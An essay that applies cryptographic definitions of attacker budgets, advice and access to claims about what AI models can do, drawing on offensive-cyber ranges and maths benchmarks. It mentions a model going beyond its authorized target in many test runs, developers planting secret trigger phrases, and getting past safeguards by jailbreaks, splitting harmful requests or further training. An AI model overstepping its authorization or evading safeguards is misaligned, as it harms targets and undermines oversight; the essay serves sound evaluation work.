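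Their attack on AES-128 uses an idea that Martin Hellman published in 1980. The attacker picks a key, encrypts a fixed block with it, treats the slightly altered result as the next key, and continues for 2^43 steps. The attacker stores only the two ends of this chain in a table. A table of 2^43 chains covers about 2^86 keys. To find an unknown key, the attacker applies the same steps to the ciphertext until they reach the end of a stored chain, then replays that chain from its start. One table covers only about 2^-42 of all keys, so the full attack needs about 2^43 tables, each with a different alteration. Once the tables exist, the attack takes about 2^86 steps and succeeds with high probability. Building them takes about 2^128 steps, as many as trying every key.

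For P-256, an elliptic curve that NIST standardized for public-key cryptography, a similar attack takes about 2^86 steps to run and 2^170 to find. The standard attack without preparation takes 2^128. (These figures rest on well-tested heuristics, not proofs.)

The usual definition counts the tables toward an adversary's running time, which includes the length of its program. In a talk about the paper, Bernstein and Lange recall that a definition from 1994 counted only the steps a program executes. Under that definition, a program that contains every secret key and branches on each bit of a P-256 public key finishes in 258 steps. Counting the program's length rules out this program but still allows tables of 2^86 entries.

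The conjecture about AES-128 is therefore false as written. It limits an adversary with 2^80 AES computations to an advantage of about 2^-48, but Bernstein and Lange's cost formula implies that there is an attack of that size that succeeds with probability roughly 1 in 40. They see no danger to anyone who uses AES or P-256, and conjecture that nobody will ever print out the P-256 attack. They blame the definition, because it counts every algorithm that runs in a given time, including those that no attacker can carry out.

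Bernstein and Lange argue that overestimating the attacker can reduce security, because users have limited resources and the overestimate differs from system to system. They describe a user of DSA, a signature system, whose resources allow at most a 3072-bit number p and a 256-bit number q. The attack that nobody can find makes q look weak, so the user lengthens q to 330 bits, shortens p to 2705 bits to stay within the same limits, and ends up less secure. An AI company that treated every existing prompt as a threat, even those nobody can find, could similarly put its safeguards on the wrong model.

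### The prompt that contains the answer

With a language model, anyone can write down the trivial adversary, a prompt that contains the solution and an instruction to repeat it. Almost any model then "succeeds", so "there is a prompt under which M does X" is true of almost every M, for every X whose solution is a text short enough to fit in a prompt.

*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is a Transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) of fixed, finite size that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. The prompt works like a computer program, so we learn as little about this network from knowing that a suitable prompt exists as we learn about a laptop from knowing that a suitable program exists.

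The invented claim about 200 flawed programs has this defect. An elicitor whose prompt lists all 200 solutions stays well within $50 and wins almost every time, so the "can" claim is true of any model that can copy. Subtracting the baseline removes the credit for copying only if the people without M also have the list, and then every model's advantage is zero.

No honest tester would submit that prompt, but testers do give models hints, worked examples and carefully tuned instructions, so the definition needs a rule for these.

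### Fresh tasks

Cryptographers usually fix the hash game by replacing the single function with a family of functions, in which each key K selects one. The adversary receives a randomly chosen K and must find a collision in the function it selects. An adversary that relied on stored collisions would need one for nearly every key, which is too many to store.

The equivalent for a capability claim is to fix the elicitor first, then draw the tasks from a pool too large to memorize. A prompt with 200 stored solutions covers all of a 200-task list but only 0.02% of a pool of a million tasks. A tester could generate such a pool automatically or commission new tasks after fixing the elicitor.

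This repair changes the question, however. NIST never said that it drew the hash function SHA-1 at random from a family, and Rogaway notes that cryptanalysts want a collision in the one function NIST specified. For the same reason, Bernstein and Lange object to replacing AES with a family of 2^128 variants, which nobody uses and cryptanalysts have little reason to study. Likewise, a regulator may care about one task, such as making a particular toxin, and a success rate on random chemistry problems is only indirect evidence about that task.

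Bernstein and Lange also point out that any reasonable family built around RSA-3072, a widely used public-key system, seems open to the same advance preparation, because one set of tables works for every key of that length. Similarly, a prompt that teaches a general method for finding memory errors works on new programs as well as old ones. Fresh tasks make stored answers useless, but stored methods still work, and a good method may have taken a lot of effort to find.

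### Publishing the elicitor

Rogaway keeps the hash function fixed and changes the theorems about it. The usual theorem about a signature scheme is that if an effective attack on the scheme exists, then an effective collision finder exists. This guarantees nothing, because the collision finder exists anyway. In his version, anyone who knows an attack can turn it into a collision finder, because the proof gives the reduction explicitly. So nobody can break the scheme as long as nobody can find collisions. A stronger version requires only the ability to run the attack, without seeing how it works.

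Someone who makes a "can" claim can do the equivalent by publishing the elicitor, including its prompts, scaffold and settings. Readers can then run it and check whether it contains the answers. If publishing it is too dangerous, the company could let outside testers run it on fresh tasks without reading it, though the testers would have to rely more on the results and less on the explanation.

Bernstein and Lange object that Rogaway never defines "explicitly given". They construct a proof that lists, for every possible pair of strings, a program that prints that pair. One of these programs must work, so the proof is valid, but it is absurdly long and also "proves" insecure schemes secure. Writing the algorithm into the theorem seems to close the loophole, but it makes theorems long and tedious to combine, and some standard proofs no longer fit the format.

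The lesson for capability claims is to publish the actual prompt. If a claim says only that one of 10,000 prompts works, the reader still has to find which one. The complaint about length also applies, because a claim that includes an entire scaffold is unwieldy and, strictly, needs restating after every bug fix. Nor does this approach work for claims that a model cannot do something, since they have no elicitor to publish.

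### Limiting the advice

Another approach allows advice but limits its length. Hhan, Jo and Liu (2026), in *An Operator-Norm Approach to Security with Quantum Advice*, explain why cryptographers take advice seriously: a few standard hash functions and ciphers serve many applications for years, so an attacker can afford a lot of preparation. In their games, the adversary receives advice of size S about a random function, then faces a fresh challenge and makes at most T queries. For recovering an input from its output, they cite a bound on the success probability of the order of

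(ST + T^2)/N,

where N is the number of possible inputs. (S and T count quantum bits and quantum queries here.) If S and T are both 2^40 and N is 2^128, the bound is about 2^-47, ignoring constants. Salting, which adds a random value to each use of the function, makes advice less useful. With K possible salts, Hhan and colleagues prove a bound for a closely related game in which the advice term is ST/(KN) instead of ST/N.

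For a language model, S would be the length of the hints, examples and task-specific instructions, and T the number of calls to the model. A report could set the limits at "at most 2,000 tokens of task-specific text and 50 calls". Changing the names and numbers in each task would act as a salt, because an answer stored for one version would be wrong for the next. But there is no reason to expect a similar formula, because ten good examples may help a model with every task in the pool, while a random function's output at one point gives no information about its output elsewhere.

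The length of advice is also a poor guide to how hard it is to find. Bernstein and Lange describe an attack that takes two blocks of cipher output, appends a fixed 192-bit string (the advice), hashes the result and uses the first bit to guess whether AES produced the blocks. So many 192-bit strings exist that one of them almost certainly gives an advantage of about 2^-61, far more than trying keys would give in the same time. Finding that string, which at 24 bytes is shorter than most sentences, would mean searching about 2^189 strings, with 2^128 hashes for each. A textbook pasted into a prompt is much longer, but takes almost no work to find.

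### Charging for the search

Bernstein and Lange recommend charging for the search directly. Instead of taking the maximum over all affordable attacks, they take it over small, affordable programs that print affordable attacks. The printing program has to be small, or it could simply contain the attack. The success probability includes the program's own random choices; otherwise a tiny program that prints random characters would get full credit for the rare occasion when it prints a brilliant attack. (They also recommend charging for hardware as well as time.)

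Cap can follow the same pattern. Let G be a search procedure, which may include people, software and trial runs, and let Z be the information G has at the start. Then

Cap(M; O, B_find, B_run, Z) is the maximum, over all G, of Pr[the elicitor that G produces wins using M].

G starts from Z and spends at most B_find to produce an elicitor, which spends at most B_run. Under these limits, a prompt that contains the answer counts only if the answer is in Z or G can find it within B_find.

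Bernstein and Lange raise several difficulties with their own proposal. Existing theorems need restating to track the size and cost of the printing program. Real attackers may not be small, since many people working together have written operating systems of several gigabytes. An experienced penetration tester also brings knowledge that no short file contains, and Z has to include that knowledge.

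The size limit fails when the answer is short. Bernstein and Lange think their definition makes sense for hash functions with outputs of a megabyte or more, but they leave SHA-512 as an open problem because a small program could contain a collision. Many tasks for language models have answers of only a few words, so a tester has to control where G's information comes from, because even a short G can contain the answer.

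They also consider a manufacturer who picks two random gigabyte-long strings and alters a hash function so that both give the same output. No small program will find this collision, but the manufacturer knows it. A developer could similarly train a model to respond to a secret phrase. "Nobody can find a prompt that makes M do X" might then be true of everyone except the developer, so we have to specify whose knowledge Z contains.

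### Hints, tuned scaffolds and leaked solutions

Suppose an evaluator tells a model which of a program's 1,000 functions contains a flaw. With this hint, the model triggers the flaw half the time on a $2 budget. The hint carries about 10 bits of information, since 2^10 is 1,024. Someone without it could try every function in turn and reach the same success rate for at most $2,000, provided they can recognize a success. In general, a hint of S bits saves at most a factor of 2^S in budget. The evaluator can therefore report "50% for $2 with the location, or at most $2,000 without it". For a 200-bit hint, the second figure would be astronomical, so the result would only describe people who already have the hint.

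Hints can be less obvious than this. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) trained AI agents on written criticism from an expert model that could see the reference solution and the evaluation criteria. When the expert lost access to this information, the agents' success fell by 7.5% on average. Much shorter instructions for the expert made little difference as long as it kept the information. The experiment concerned training, but an evaluator who knows the answer and offers "general" advice during a test may also give away more than intended.

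A scaffold tuned on the test tasks picks up advice through selection. If an engineer tries 50 variants, each with a true success rate of 30%, on the same 200 tasks, the best will score about 37% by luck (assuming their results vary independently). On fresh tasks, it should score about 30%. If a variant still scores 37% on fresh tasks, the improvement is probably real, but the claim should then include the cost of finding it. At $5 a run, testing 50 variants on 200 tasks costs $50,000.

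When the training data contain the solutions, the advice is in M itself. It uses none of the elicitor's budget, and the "can" claim holds for those tasks. A tester can sometimes detect such advice by comparing the length of a solution with the length of the prompt that produces it. Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, look for the shortest prompt that makes a model output a given text exactly. They count the text as memorized if the ratio of its length to the prompt's exceeds a chosen threshold, such as the ratio an ordinary compression program achieves. If 20 tokens produce a particular 1,000-token solution word for word, most of the solution must have come from the model. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, likens this to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program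 that produces a given string. A failed search doesn't show that the model lacks the solution, since the search may have missed a short prompt, and the model may contain a solution without reproducing its exact words.

### Sharing the cost of a search

Suppose the $50,000 scaffold works, and each later run costs $5. If n users split the cost of the search equally and each makes r runs, each user pays 50,000/n + 5r dollars.

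| Users | Share of the search | Total per user, 1 run | Total per user, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $50,005 | $50,500 |
| 100 | $500 | $505 | $1,000 |
| 10,000 | $5 | $10 | $505 |

If a human expert charges $300 for the same task, the scaffold is cheaper once 170 users share it and run it once each. All of these users can truthfully say that M does the task, but "for $5" leaves out most of the cost in the first two rows.

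Some searches are infeasible even when many targets share the result. Bernstein and Lange apply the P-256 attack to 2^40 targets, about a trillion. Running it on all of them takes 2^125 steps in total, but the search that comes first takes 2^170 steps, or 2^130 per target. Nobody can complete 2^170 steps, and all of them must be done before the first target can be broken. By contrast, many companies and criminal groups can raise $50,000 for a search. A claim should therefore give the full cost of the search as well as the share per user, because the full cost determines whether anyone will build the scaffold.

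Once somebody publishes the scaffold, each later user pays $5 per run and doesn't have to spend the original $50,000. The claim that nobody acting alone with $50 can get M to do X could therefore become false when the scaffold is published, even though M hasn't changed. In the notation above, publication adds the scaffold to Z. A theft or a leak has the same effect for whoever receives the scaffold.

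Public knowledge of how to prompt a model, Z, normally grows. A "cannot" claim therefore needs a date, because newly published prompts may make it false, while a "can" claim stays true. Rogaway accepts a similar time limit in cryptography. If a signature scheme is secure until someone learns to factor huge numbers, and that takes another hundred years, the scheme protects its users for those hundred years. But public knowledge of how to prompt a particular model can change within a day. A company that keeps a $50,000 scaffold in-house should therefore make two claims about outsiders, one for people who would have to repeat the search and one for people who obtain the scaffold for free.

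## What to count in the budget

A budget should list each resource separately unless someone can justify combining them into one total. An elicitor with plenty of money but only one weekend may fail where someone with $100 and a year of evenings succeeds. Cryptographers have long disagreed about how to add such resources up.

### The resources on each side

| Cryptography | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
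| Time: the steps an attack executes | Tokens, or the computation behind them |
| Memory: what the attack has to store | Hardware, for an elicitor who runs the model from its weights |
| Queries to the oracle | Attempts, and any feedback on whether an answer is correct |
| Circuit depth: steps that have to follow one another | Wall-clock time |
| Preparation, such as building tables | Training computation, and the search for prompts and scaffolds |
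| Labour, which the definitions leave out | Expert hours |

Most of the items in the right-hand column cost money, but their prices vary. One model's tokens may cost several times as much as another's, so token counts are hard to compare across models. Prices also change over time, which makes dollar figures from different years hard to compare.

Wall-clock time matters even to an elicitor with unlimited money. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two ways to use the same number of tokens: one long run, in which the model explores and corrects its mistakes, or several short runs, any of which may succeed. If each step depends on the one before, ten one-hour runs can't replace a ten-hour run.

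The budget should include training computation only if the elicitor has to do that training. Someone who prompts a public model can leave out its original training, but someone who trains the weights further should count the additional computation. A government that wants to know what a rival could build from scratch should count all the training computation.

### Time alone, or chip area times time

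The simplest measure of an attack in cryptography counts its steps and ignores the memory it uses. By this measure, Bernstein and Lange's table attack on AES-128 easily beats key search, since it takes about 2^86 steps once the tables exist and key search takes 2^128. But the tables have 2^86 entries, and an attacker with enough money to store them could have bought an enormous number of key-searching processors instead.

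Bernstein and Lange therefore prefer to measure an attack by the chip area it occupies multiplied by the time it runs. Suppose 2^43 processors work on the 2^43 tables simultaneously, so that the attack finishes in about 2^43 steps. The tables occupy an area of about 2^86 throughout, so area times time is about 2^86 × 2^43 = 2^129. Key search needs almost no memory, and its area times time stays at 2^128. These figures count a table entry and a processor as equally large and ignore the work of building the tables. The table attack is far better than key search if only time is counted, but slightly worse when measured by area times time.

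Some cryptographers count only time because the resulting figure is easy to reproduce and a fall in the price of memory can't make it overstate security.

Gupta and Rana (2026), in *GAUGE*, a preprint, treat the cost measure as an input. In a simple case, they write the cost of an attack in bits as

cost = (log2 of time) + c × (log2 of memory),

where the weight c is 0 for time alone and 1 for time multiplied by memory. Their main example is ML-KEM-768, a public-key scheme that NIST standardized to withstand quantum computers. The best known attack on an ordinary computer takes about 2^186 steps and 2^132 units of memory, so its cost is about 186 + 132c bits. NIST's reference point for this scheme is AES-192, which costs 192 bits at every c. With c = 0, ML-KEM-768 is 6 bits easier to break than AES-192, and with c = 1 it is 126 bits harder.

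The order flips at c = 0.045. Since c is an exponent, this means multiplying the time by the memory raised to the power 0.045, a factor of about 2^6. Gupta and Rana describe it as counting memory at 4.5% of time, which treats the exponent as a percentage. The 6-bit deficit is also less certain than it looks, because the figure of 2^186 leaves out smaller factors in the running time.

Gupta and Rana then consider rankings that may place one scheme above another only if the first is at least as hard to break under every cost measure that somebody has seriously defended. They prove that no such ranking can order two schemes that swap places between two of these measures, because whichever scheme is placed higher is easier to break under one of them.

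The preprint's "rating trilemma" concerns single-number ratings, such as "128 bits of security". A rating should never rank a scheme above one that does better under every measure, it should compare every pair of schemes, and it should not depend on how one weights the resources or which resources one lists. When the order of the schemes depends on the measure, neither a weighted average nor a worst-case rating can meet all three demands. Whether another kind of rating could is an open question. One can still use an average, but somebody has to choose the weights, because no measurement supplies them. The preprint is unreliable on who holds which view, since its abstract and main text contradict each other about whether NIST or the French and German security agencies count memory, but this doesn't affect the theorems.

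Suppose model A finds a flaw for $200 in four hours, and model B finds it for $50 in forty hours. A buyer who needs the answer today should choose A, but a buyer with only $100 can't afford it and should choose B. Ranking either model first requires a decision about how much money an hour is worth, which league tables usually omit.

### NIST's categories

When NIST called for post-quantum schemes in 2016, it defined five security categories by comparison with existing standards instead of by absolute figures. A scheme belongs to category 1 if every attack on it needs at least about as many resources as finding a 128-bit AES key. Categories 3 and 5 use 192-bit and 256-bit AES keys in the same way, and categories 2 and 4 use collisions in standard hash functions. The comparison has to hold under every measure that NIST considers relevant to practical security, so designers can't qualify a scheme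 by choosing a favourable measure.

NIST also limited the attacker to 2^64 queries, which are decryptions of chosen ciphertexts for an encryption scheme and signatures for a signature scheme.

The limit on depth is there because of Grover's algorithm, a quantum method that searches N keys in about √N steps. For AES-128 that would be 2^64 steps, which must run one after another. If no machine can complete more than D steps in sequence, the attacker has to divide the keys among M machines, each of which needs √(N/M) steps. Setting this equal to D gives M = N/D^2, and the total work is M × D = N/D. If D is 2^40, the attack on AES-128 needs 2^48 quantum computers and 2^88 steps in total, about 17 million times the work needed without a depth limit. NIST suggested considering depths from 2^40 logic gates, roughly what a quantum computer might perform in a year, up to 2^96.

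A comparison of this kind remains valid when the price of computation changes. If computation becomes a thousand times cheaper, breaking the scheme and breaking AES both become cheaper, so the scheme's category doesn't change.

AI evaluators use the time a human expert needs as a reference point. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that resemble AISI's own and take experts 16 minutes. Human time is a much less exact reference point than AES. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, and a different group of experts might be faster or slower.

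### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

AI companies have announced solutions to several open problems in mathematics, often without disclosing how many attempts they made, what the computation cost or how much mathematicians helped. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, built a benchmark that fixes these quantities in advance. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 problems from a catalogue of questions posed by Paul Erdős. All were open in August 2026, and Bloom considered them significant and hard.

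A model wins by proving or disproving the statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and a separate program checks the result. Each of five models had one attempt per problem, which ended when it reached $300 or 72 hours. The models had no internet access or human help, but they could search 476,000 mathematics papers offline.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It disproved problem 74 for $218 in 15 hours and proved problem 126 for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models solved none.

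Even this carefully stated budget was not enforced correctly. In the benchmark's paper, *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom explain that OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so their software charged Astra's tokens at the prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Failed attempts ran until they had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated every cost and threw out a disproof of problem 1 because it had cost $405.

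During the runs, Astra's budget display also overstated how much money was left, which may have affected how it paced its work. The two remaining successes still support a "can" claim at $300, because anybody could build an elicitor with the same misleading display and stop it at $300. The failures are weaker evidence, since Astra might have done better with a correct display.

Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different scaffolds. Across all attempts, including the benchmark run, Astra solved five problems:

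| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The 14 successful runs cost less than $4,600 in total. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, so about 98% of the money went on runs that failed. Nobody knew beforehand which problems Astra could solve, so anyone who wants to repeat the achievement on a new list has to budget for failures too. A company that announced only the five solutions and the cost of the runs that produced them would be telling the truth about those runs, but it would leave out most of what was spent.

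Adamczewski and Bloom divide $300 by the 3% success rate and get an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per solution. The actual cost was higher, at about $12,000 per solution. The 65 failures cost about $560 each, bringing the benchmark run to around $37,000, and it produced three solutions if the $405 disproof is included. Both per-solution figures are averages over the list, so they suit a buyer who would be happy with a solution to any of the 68 problems. For problem 74, $10,000 is far too much, and for most of the others nobody knows whether Astra would find a solution at any cost.

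### A simulated network at 100 million tokens

AISI's test range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a small company's network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates a human would need 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from AISI, reports the first complete solutions, by an Anthropic model in April 2026. In May, AISI tested a newer version of that model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The last column gives intervals calculated from the counts with the standard exact method for a success rate.

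| Model | Budget per attempt | Complete solutions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 100 million tokens | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | 100 million tokens | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 (May) | 100 million tokens | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The intervals are wide because ten attempts is a small sample. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of 10%, but also with one above 50%. The rise from three successes to six could be luck, although the newer version also solved "Cooling Tower", a second range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

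The result depends heavily on the budget. According to AISI, no model finished "The Last Ones" with less than 30 million tokens. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper on the two ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the computation spent, with no plateau.

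AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports the same pattern in shorter hacking tasks, where each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even at the 50-million limit, the average run cost only about $10 and the most expensive less than $60.

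A low cap can still be useful for comparing models over time. AISI keeps its cap at 2.5 million tokens for this purpose, because without it the newest models solve nearly every task and can no longer be usefully compared. But the capped figure is a poor guide to what an attacker could do. AISI estimates that the best models can reliably complete tasks that take an expert about 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours when given 50 million.

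More tokens don't help on every task. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suspects that extra computation helps mainly when the model can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds.

By December 2026, "The Last Ones" was no longer AISI's hardest test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, against $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model is better on both measures, so it ranks first at any exchange rate between money and time. The range had no human defenders, and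 AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. An outsider with $168 and a public account would therefore not get the same result.

### Budgets for human attackers

A budget such as "100 million tokens" doesn't correspond to anyone in particular. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, Nevo and colleagues describe five classes of attacker who might try to steal a model. Each class comes with people, time and money for one operation:

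| Class | People | Time | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 1 | several days | up to $1,000 |
| Professional opportunists | 1 | several weeks | up to $10,000 |
| Criminal syndicates and insiders | 10 | several months | up to $1 million |
| Leading state agencies, ordinary operations | 100 | a year | up to $10 million |
| Leading state agencies, top priorities | 1,000 | years | up to $1 billion |

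The classes also differ in skill, infrastructure and access, which money can't always buy in the time available. RAND wrote them for theft, but they can serve as the B in a capability claim. "No amateur can get M to do X" would then mean that every elicitor with $1,000, several days and one person's general knowledge of computer security fails. An amateur could afford one attempt in Epoch AI's benchmark. A professional opportunist couldn't afford the $220,000 for all the attempts, but a criminal syndicate easily could.

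### How much error a claim can absorb

The top agency's $1 billion budget is a million times the amateur's $1,000, or about 2^20 times. A cipher designer can allow for that range by making the key 20 bits longer, which adds almost no work for the user.

Key lengths leave room for mistakes as well. Suppose the designers of AES-128 overlooked a trick that makes key search a thousand times faster, reducing it from 2^128 steps to about 2^118. A million machines that each perform a trillion AES computations a second would still need about ten billion years, instead of ten trillion, so no user would have to do anything differently.

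AI budgets have no such margin, because evaluators set them close to what people actually spend. In Epoch AI's main run, a factor-of-two pricing error changed the number of solved problems from two to three. On AISI's range, Mythos Preview succeeded three times in ten with a little over three times the budget at which no model succeeds.

An evaluator can't widen the margin by lengthening a key, but they can test with far more money than the attackers of concern have. On Epoch AI's benchmark, a thousandfold margin would cost $300,000 per problem, or about $20 million per model. They can also extrapolate from cheaper runs. If each doubling of the budget adds 5 percentage points to the success rate, then underestimating the attackers' budget a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, understates their success rate by 50 points. A model that almost never succeeds in the test could then succeed half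 the time. The extrapolation is uncertain because nobody knows at what budget the success rate levels off.

Cryptographic margins have failed too. Gupta and Rana calculate that better algorithms reduced the computation needed for the main attack on lattice schemes by a factor of about 2^78 between 2008 and 2016, at the size of ML-KEM-768, which is one such scheme. An improvement that large would have reduced a 128-bit margin to 2^50 steps, which is well within an attacker's reach. They also list SIKE, which was broken in about an hour on a laptop. A large margin protects against counting errors and gradual progress in hardware, but it may not protect against a new method of attack.

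### How a $10,000 result ages

In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If this held for Epoch AI's problems, the cost of $10,000 per solution would develop as follows:

| Years later | Prices fall 5 times a year | Prices fall 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
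| 1 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $400 | $100 |
| 3 | $80 | $10 |

A result that now takes the whole budget of RAND's professional opportunist would fit the amateur's $1,000 budget in 12 to 17 months. If attackers gained only from computation halving in price every two years, the cost of breaking a cipher would take 20 years to fall by a factor of a thousand. At the rates in the table, the cost of an AI result falls that much in three to a little over four years.

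The table may not fit this case. Gundlach and colleagues measured scores on existing benchmarks. Cheaper models soon match those scores, but that might not hold for research mathematics. The newest model is not necessarily cheaper, either. Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, so a buyer who always wants the best model may see no fall in price.

The estimate also covers whichever model reaches the score most cheaply, while Cap describes one fixed model, M. The cost of a solution from GPT-6 Astra falls only if OpenAI lowers its price, computing gets cheaper or somebody finds a better scaffold. "GPT-6 Astra solves one of these problems for about $10,000" will therefore probably stay accurate for longer than "AI solves one of these problems for about $10,000". A regulator worried about what criminals can do has to use the claim about AI in general, because criminals can switch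 models.

Capabilities can also change faster than any smooth price curve would predict. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by October 29, 2026. Many came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. A model given a published proof in its prompt can reproduce it for a few cents. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but one did, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports, and the fastest run cost about $50.

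A claim with a budget in dollars therefore needs the date of its prices, and a "cannot" claim needs an expiry date as well. If a task costs C today, the attackers of concern have B, and prices fall by a factor of r each year, the attackers can afford it after

t = log(C/B) / log(r) years.

With C/B = 10 and r between 5 and 10, this gives 1 to 1.4 years. To get ten years at the same rates, the evaluator would have to show that the task requires between ten million and ten billion times the attackers' budget. No evaluator can test at such budgets, so the practical choice is a short expiry date, with an earlier retest if a stronger model comes out.

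## What access the elicitor has

Even an unlimited budget can't always make up for missing access. A cipher may resist an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power, yet someone with a laptop may break it immediately if they can get a single altered message decrypted. Cryptographers therefore state an attacker's access separately from its budget.

### From eavesdropping to chosen ciphertexts

Cryptographers distinguish four levels of access to a cipher:

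- Ciphertext only: the attacker intercepts encrypted messages.
- Known plaintext: the attacker also learns what some of the messages say, like the observer who sees a missile take off after the command centre has sent its order.
- Chosen plaintext: the attacker picks messages and receives their encryptions, as in the left-or-right game.
- Chosen ciphertext: the attacker can also submit ciphertexts and receive their decryptions.

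Cryptographers model a chosen-ciphertext attack by adding a decryption oracle to the left-or-right game. In *Symmetric Encryption*, Bellare and Rogaway suggest that an attacker might get hold of the decrypting equipment for a while without being able to extract the key. The adversary could win trivially by asking the oracle to decrypt the ciphertext it must guess about, so the rules forbid it to submit any ciphertext that the left-or-right oracle has returned. It may submit anything else, including a ciphertext that differs from a forbidden one in a single bit.

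That one bit is enough to defeat counter mode, the method used in the earlier example to encrypt a terabyte with AES. Counter mode encrypts a running counter to produce a string of random-looking bits, called the pad. It then flips the message bits wherever the pad has a 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. Applying the same pad again restores the message. If somebody flips one bit of the ciphertext in transit, only that bit of the decrypted message changes.

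Suppose the messages are four bits long. The adversary submits the pair (0000, 1111), flips the first bit of the ciphertext it receives, and asks for the decryption of the result. If the pad happens to be 0110, this follows:

| Coin | Message | Ciphertext | After flipping the first bit | Decryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0000 | 0110 | 1110 | 1000 |
| Right | 1111 | 1001 | 0001 | 0111 |

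The decryption is 1000 or 0111 whatever the pad is, so the adversary always guesses correctly. In the formal proof the adversary flips every bit of the block, but flipping one is enough. It has an advantage of 1 after one query to each oracle and almost no computation. With chosen plaintexts alone, the earlier bound on its advantage was below 2^-55 for a terabyte.

The same attack breaks the one-time pad. Shannon's proof of its perfect secrecy covers only attackers who cannot get anything decrypted. Calling a cipher "secure" therefore means little unless the claim specifies what access the attacker has.

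Bellare and Rogaway also set separate limits on the encryption and decryption oracles in *Symmetric Encryption*, and setting the decryption limit to zero produces the chosen-plaintext game. An access level can therefore be written as a list of oracles with a limit on each. More queries to one oracle don't substitute for access to another, since a trillion encryptions could not replace this one decryption.

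### Five levels of access to a model

For a language model, the levels might look like this:

| Access level | What the elicitor may do | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded product | Type prompts into an app that may refuse or filter | Anyone with an account |
| Programming interface | Send automated queries and attach a scaffold | Developers, many outside evaluators |
| No refusals or filters | The same, with the safeguards removed | Company staff, some government testers |
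| Further training | Also train the model on examples of the elicitor's choice | Company staff, customers of a training service |
| Weights | Copy, inspect and alter the model unsupervised | The company, a thief, or everyone after publication |

The flags of Villa and colleagues cover part of this range, with black_box near the top of the table and see_model at the bottom.

As with counter mode, one step in access can reverse the conclusion. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) studied gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI was about to publish. One test was a set of written questions about biological threats, on which human experts score about 20%. The model as OpenAI meant to release it scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it further, it scored above the experts. A tester who saw only the first score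 would have learned that the model refused the questions, but not how well it could answer them.

Companies often test a "helpful-only" version of a model, which doesn't refuse requests. Wallace and colleagues use such a version of OpenAI's o3 to represent an attacker who gets past the safeguards, either with a jailbreak or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. Its performance gives a rough upper limit on what either method could get from the model, so the tester doesn't have to find the best jailbreak.

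A report has to state the access level for every figure it compares. According to OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases "without production safeguards", and Astra did so in none. The wording doesn't make clear whether Astra also ran without those safeguards.

The levels are only roughly ordered, because a guarded product may include search or memory that a plain API query lacks.

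### What the task environment allows

Besides access to the model, O includes the access that the elicitor and the model have to the task, such as tools, the internet, feedback on failed attempts and chances to retry. The two kinds of access are independent. Someone with the weights may have to attack a live system that locks them out after one mistake, while someone with an ordinary account may be able to practise on a copy of the target for months.

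The value of each item depends on the task. Web browsing accounted for a good part of the improvement in Wallace and colleagues' biology tests but hardly mattered in their hacking tests. In the hacking tests, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

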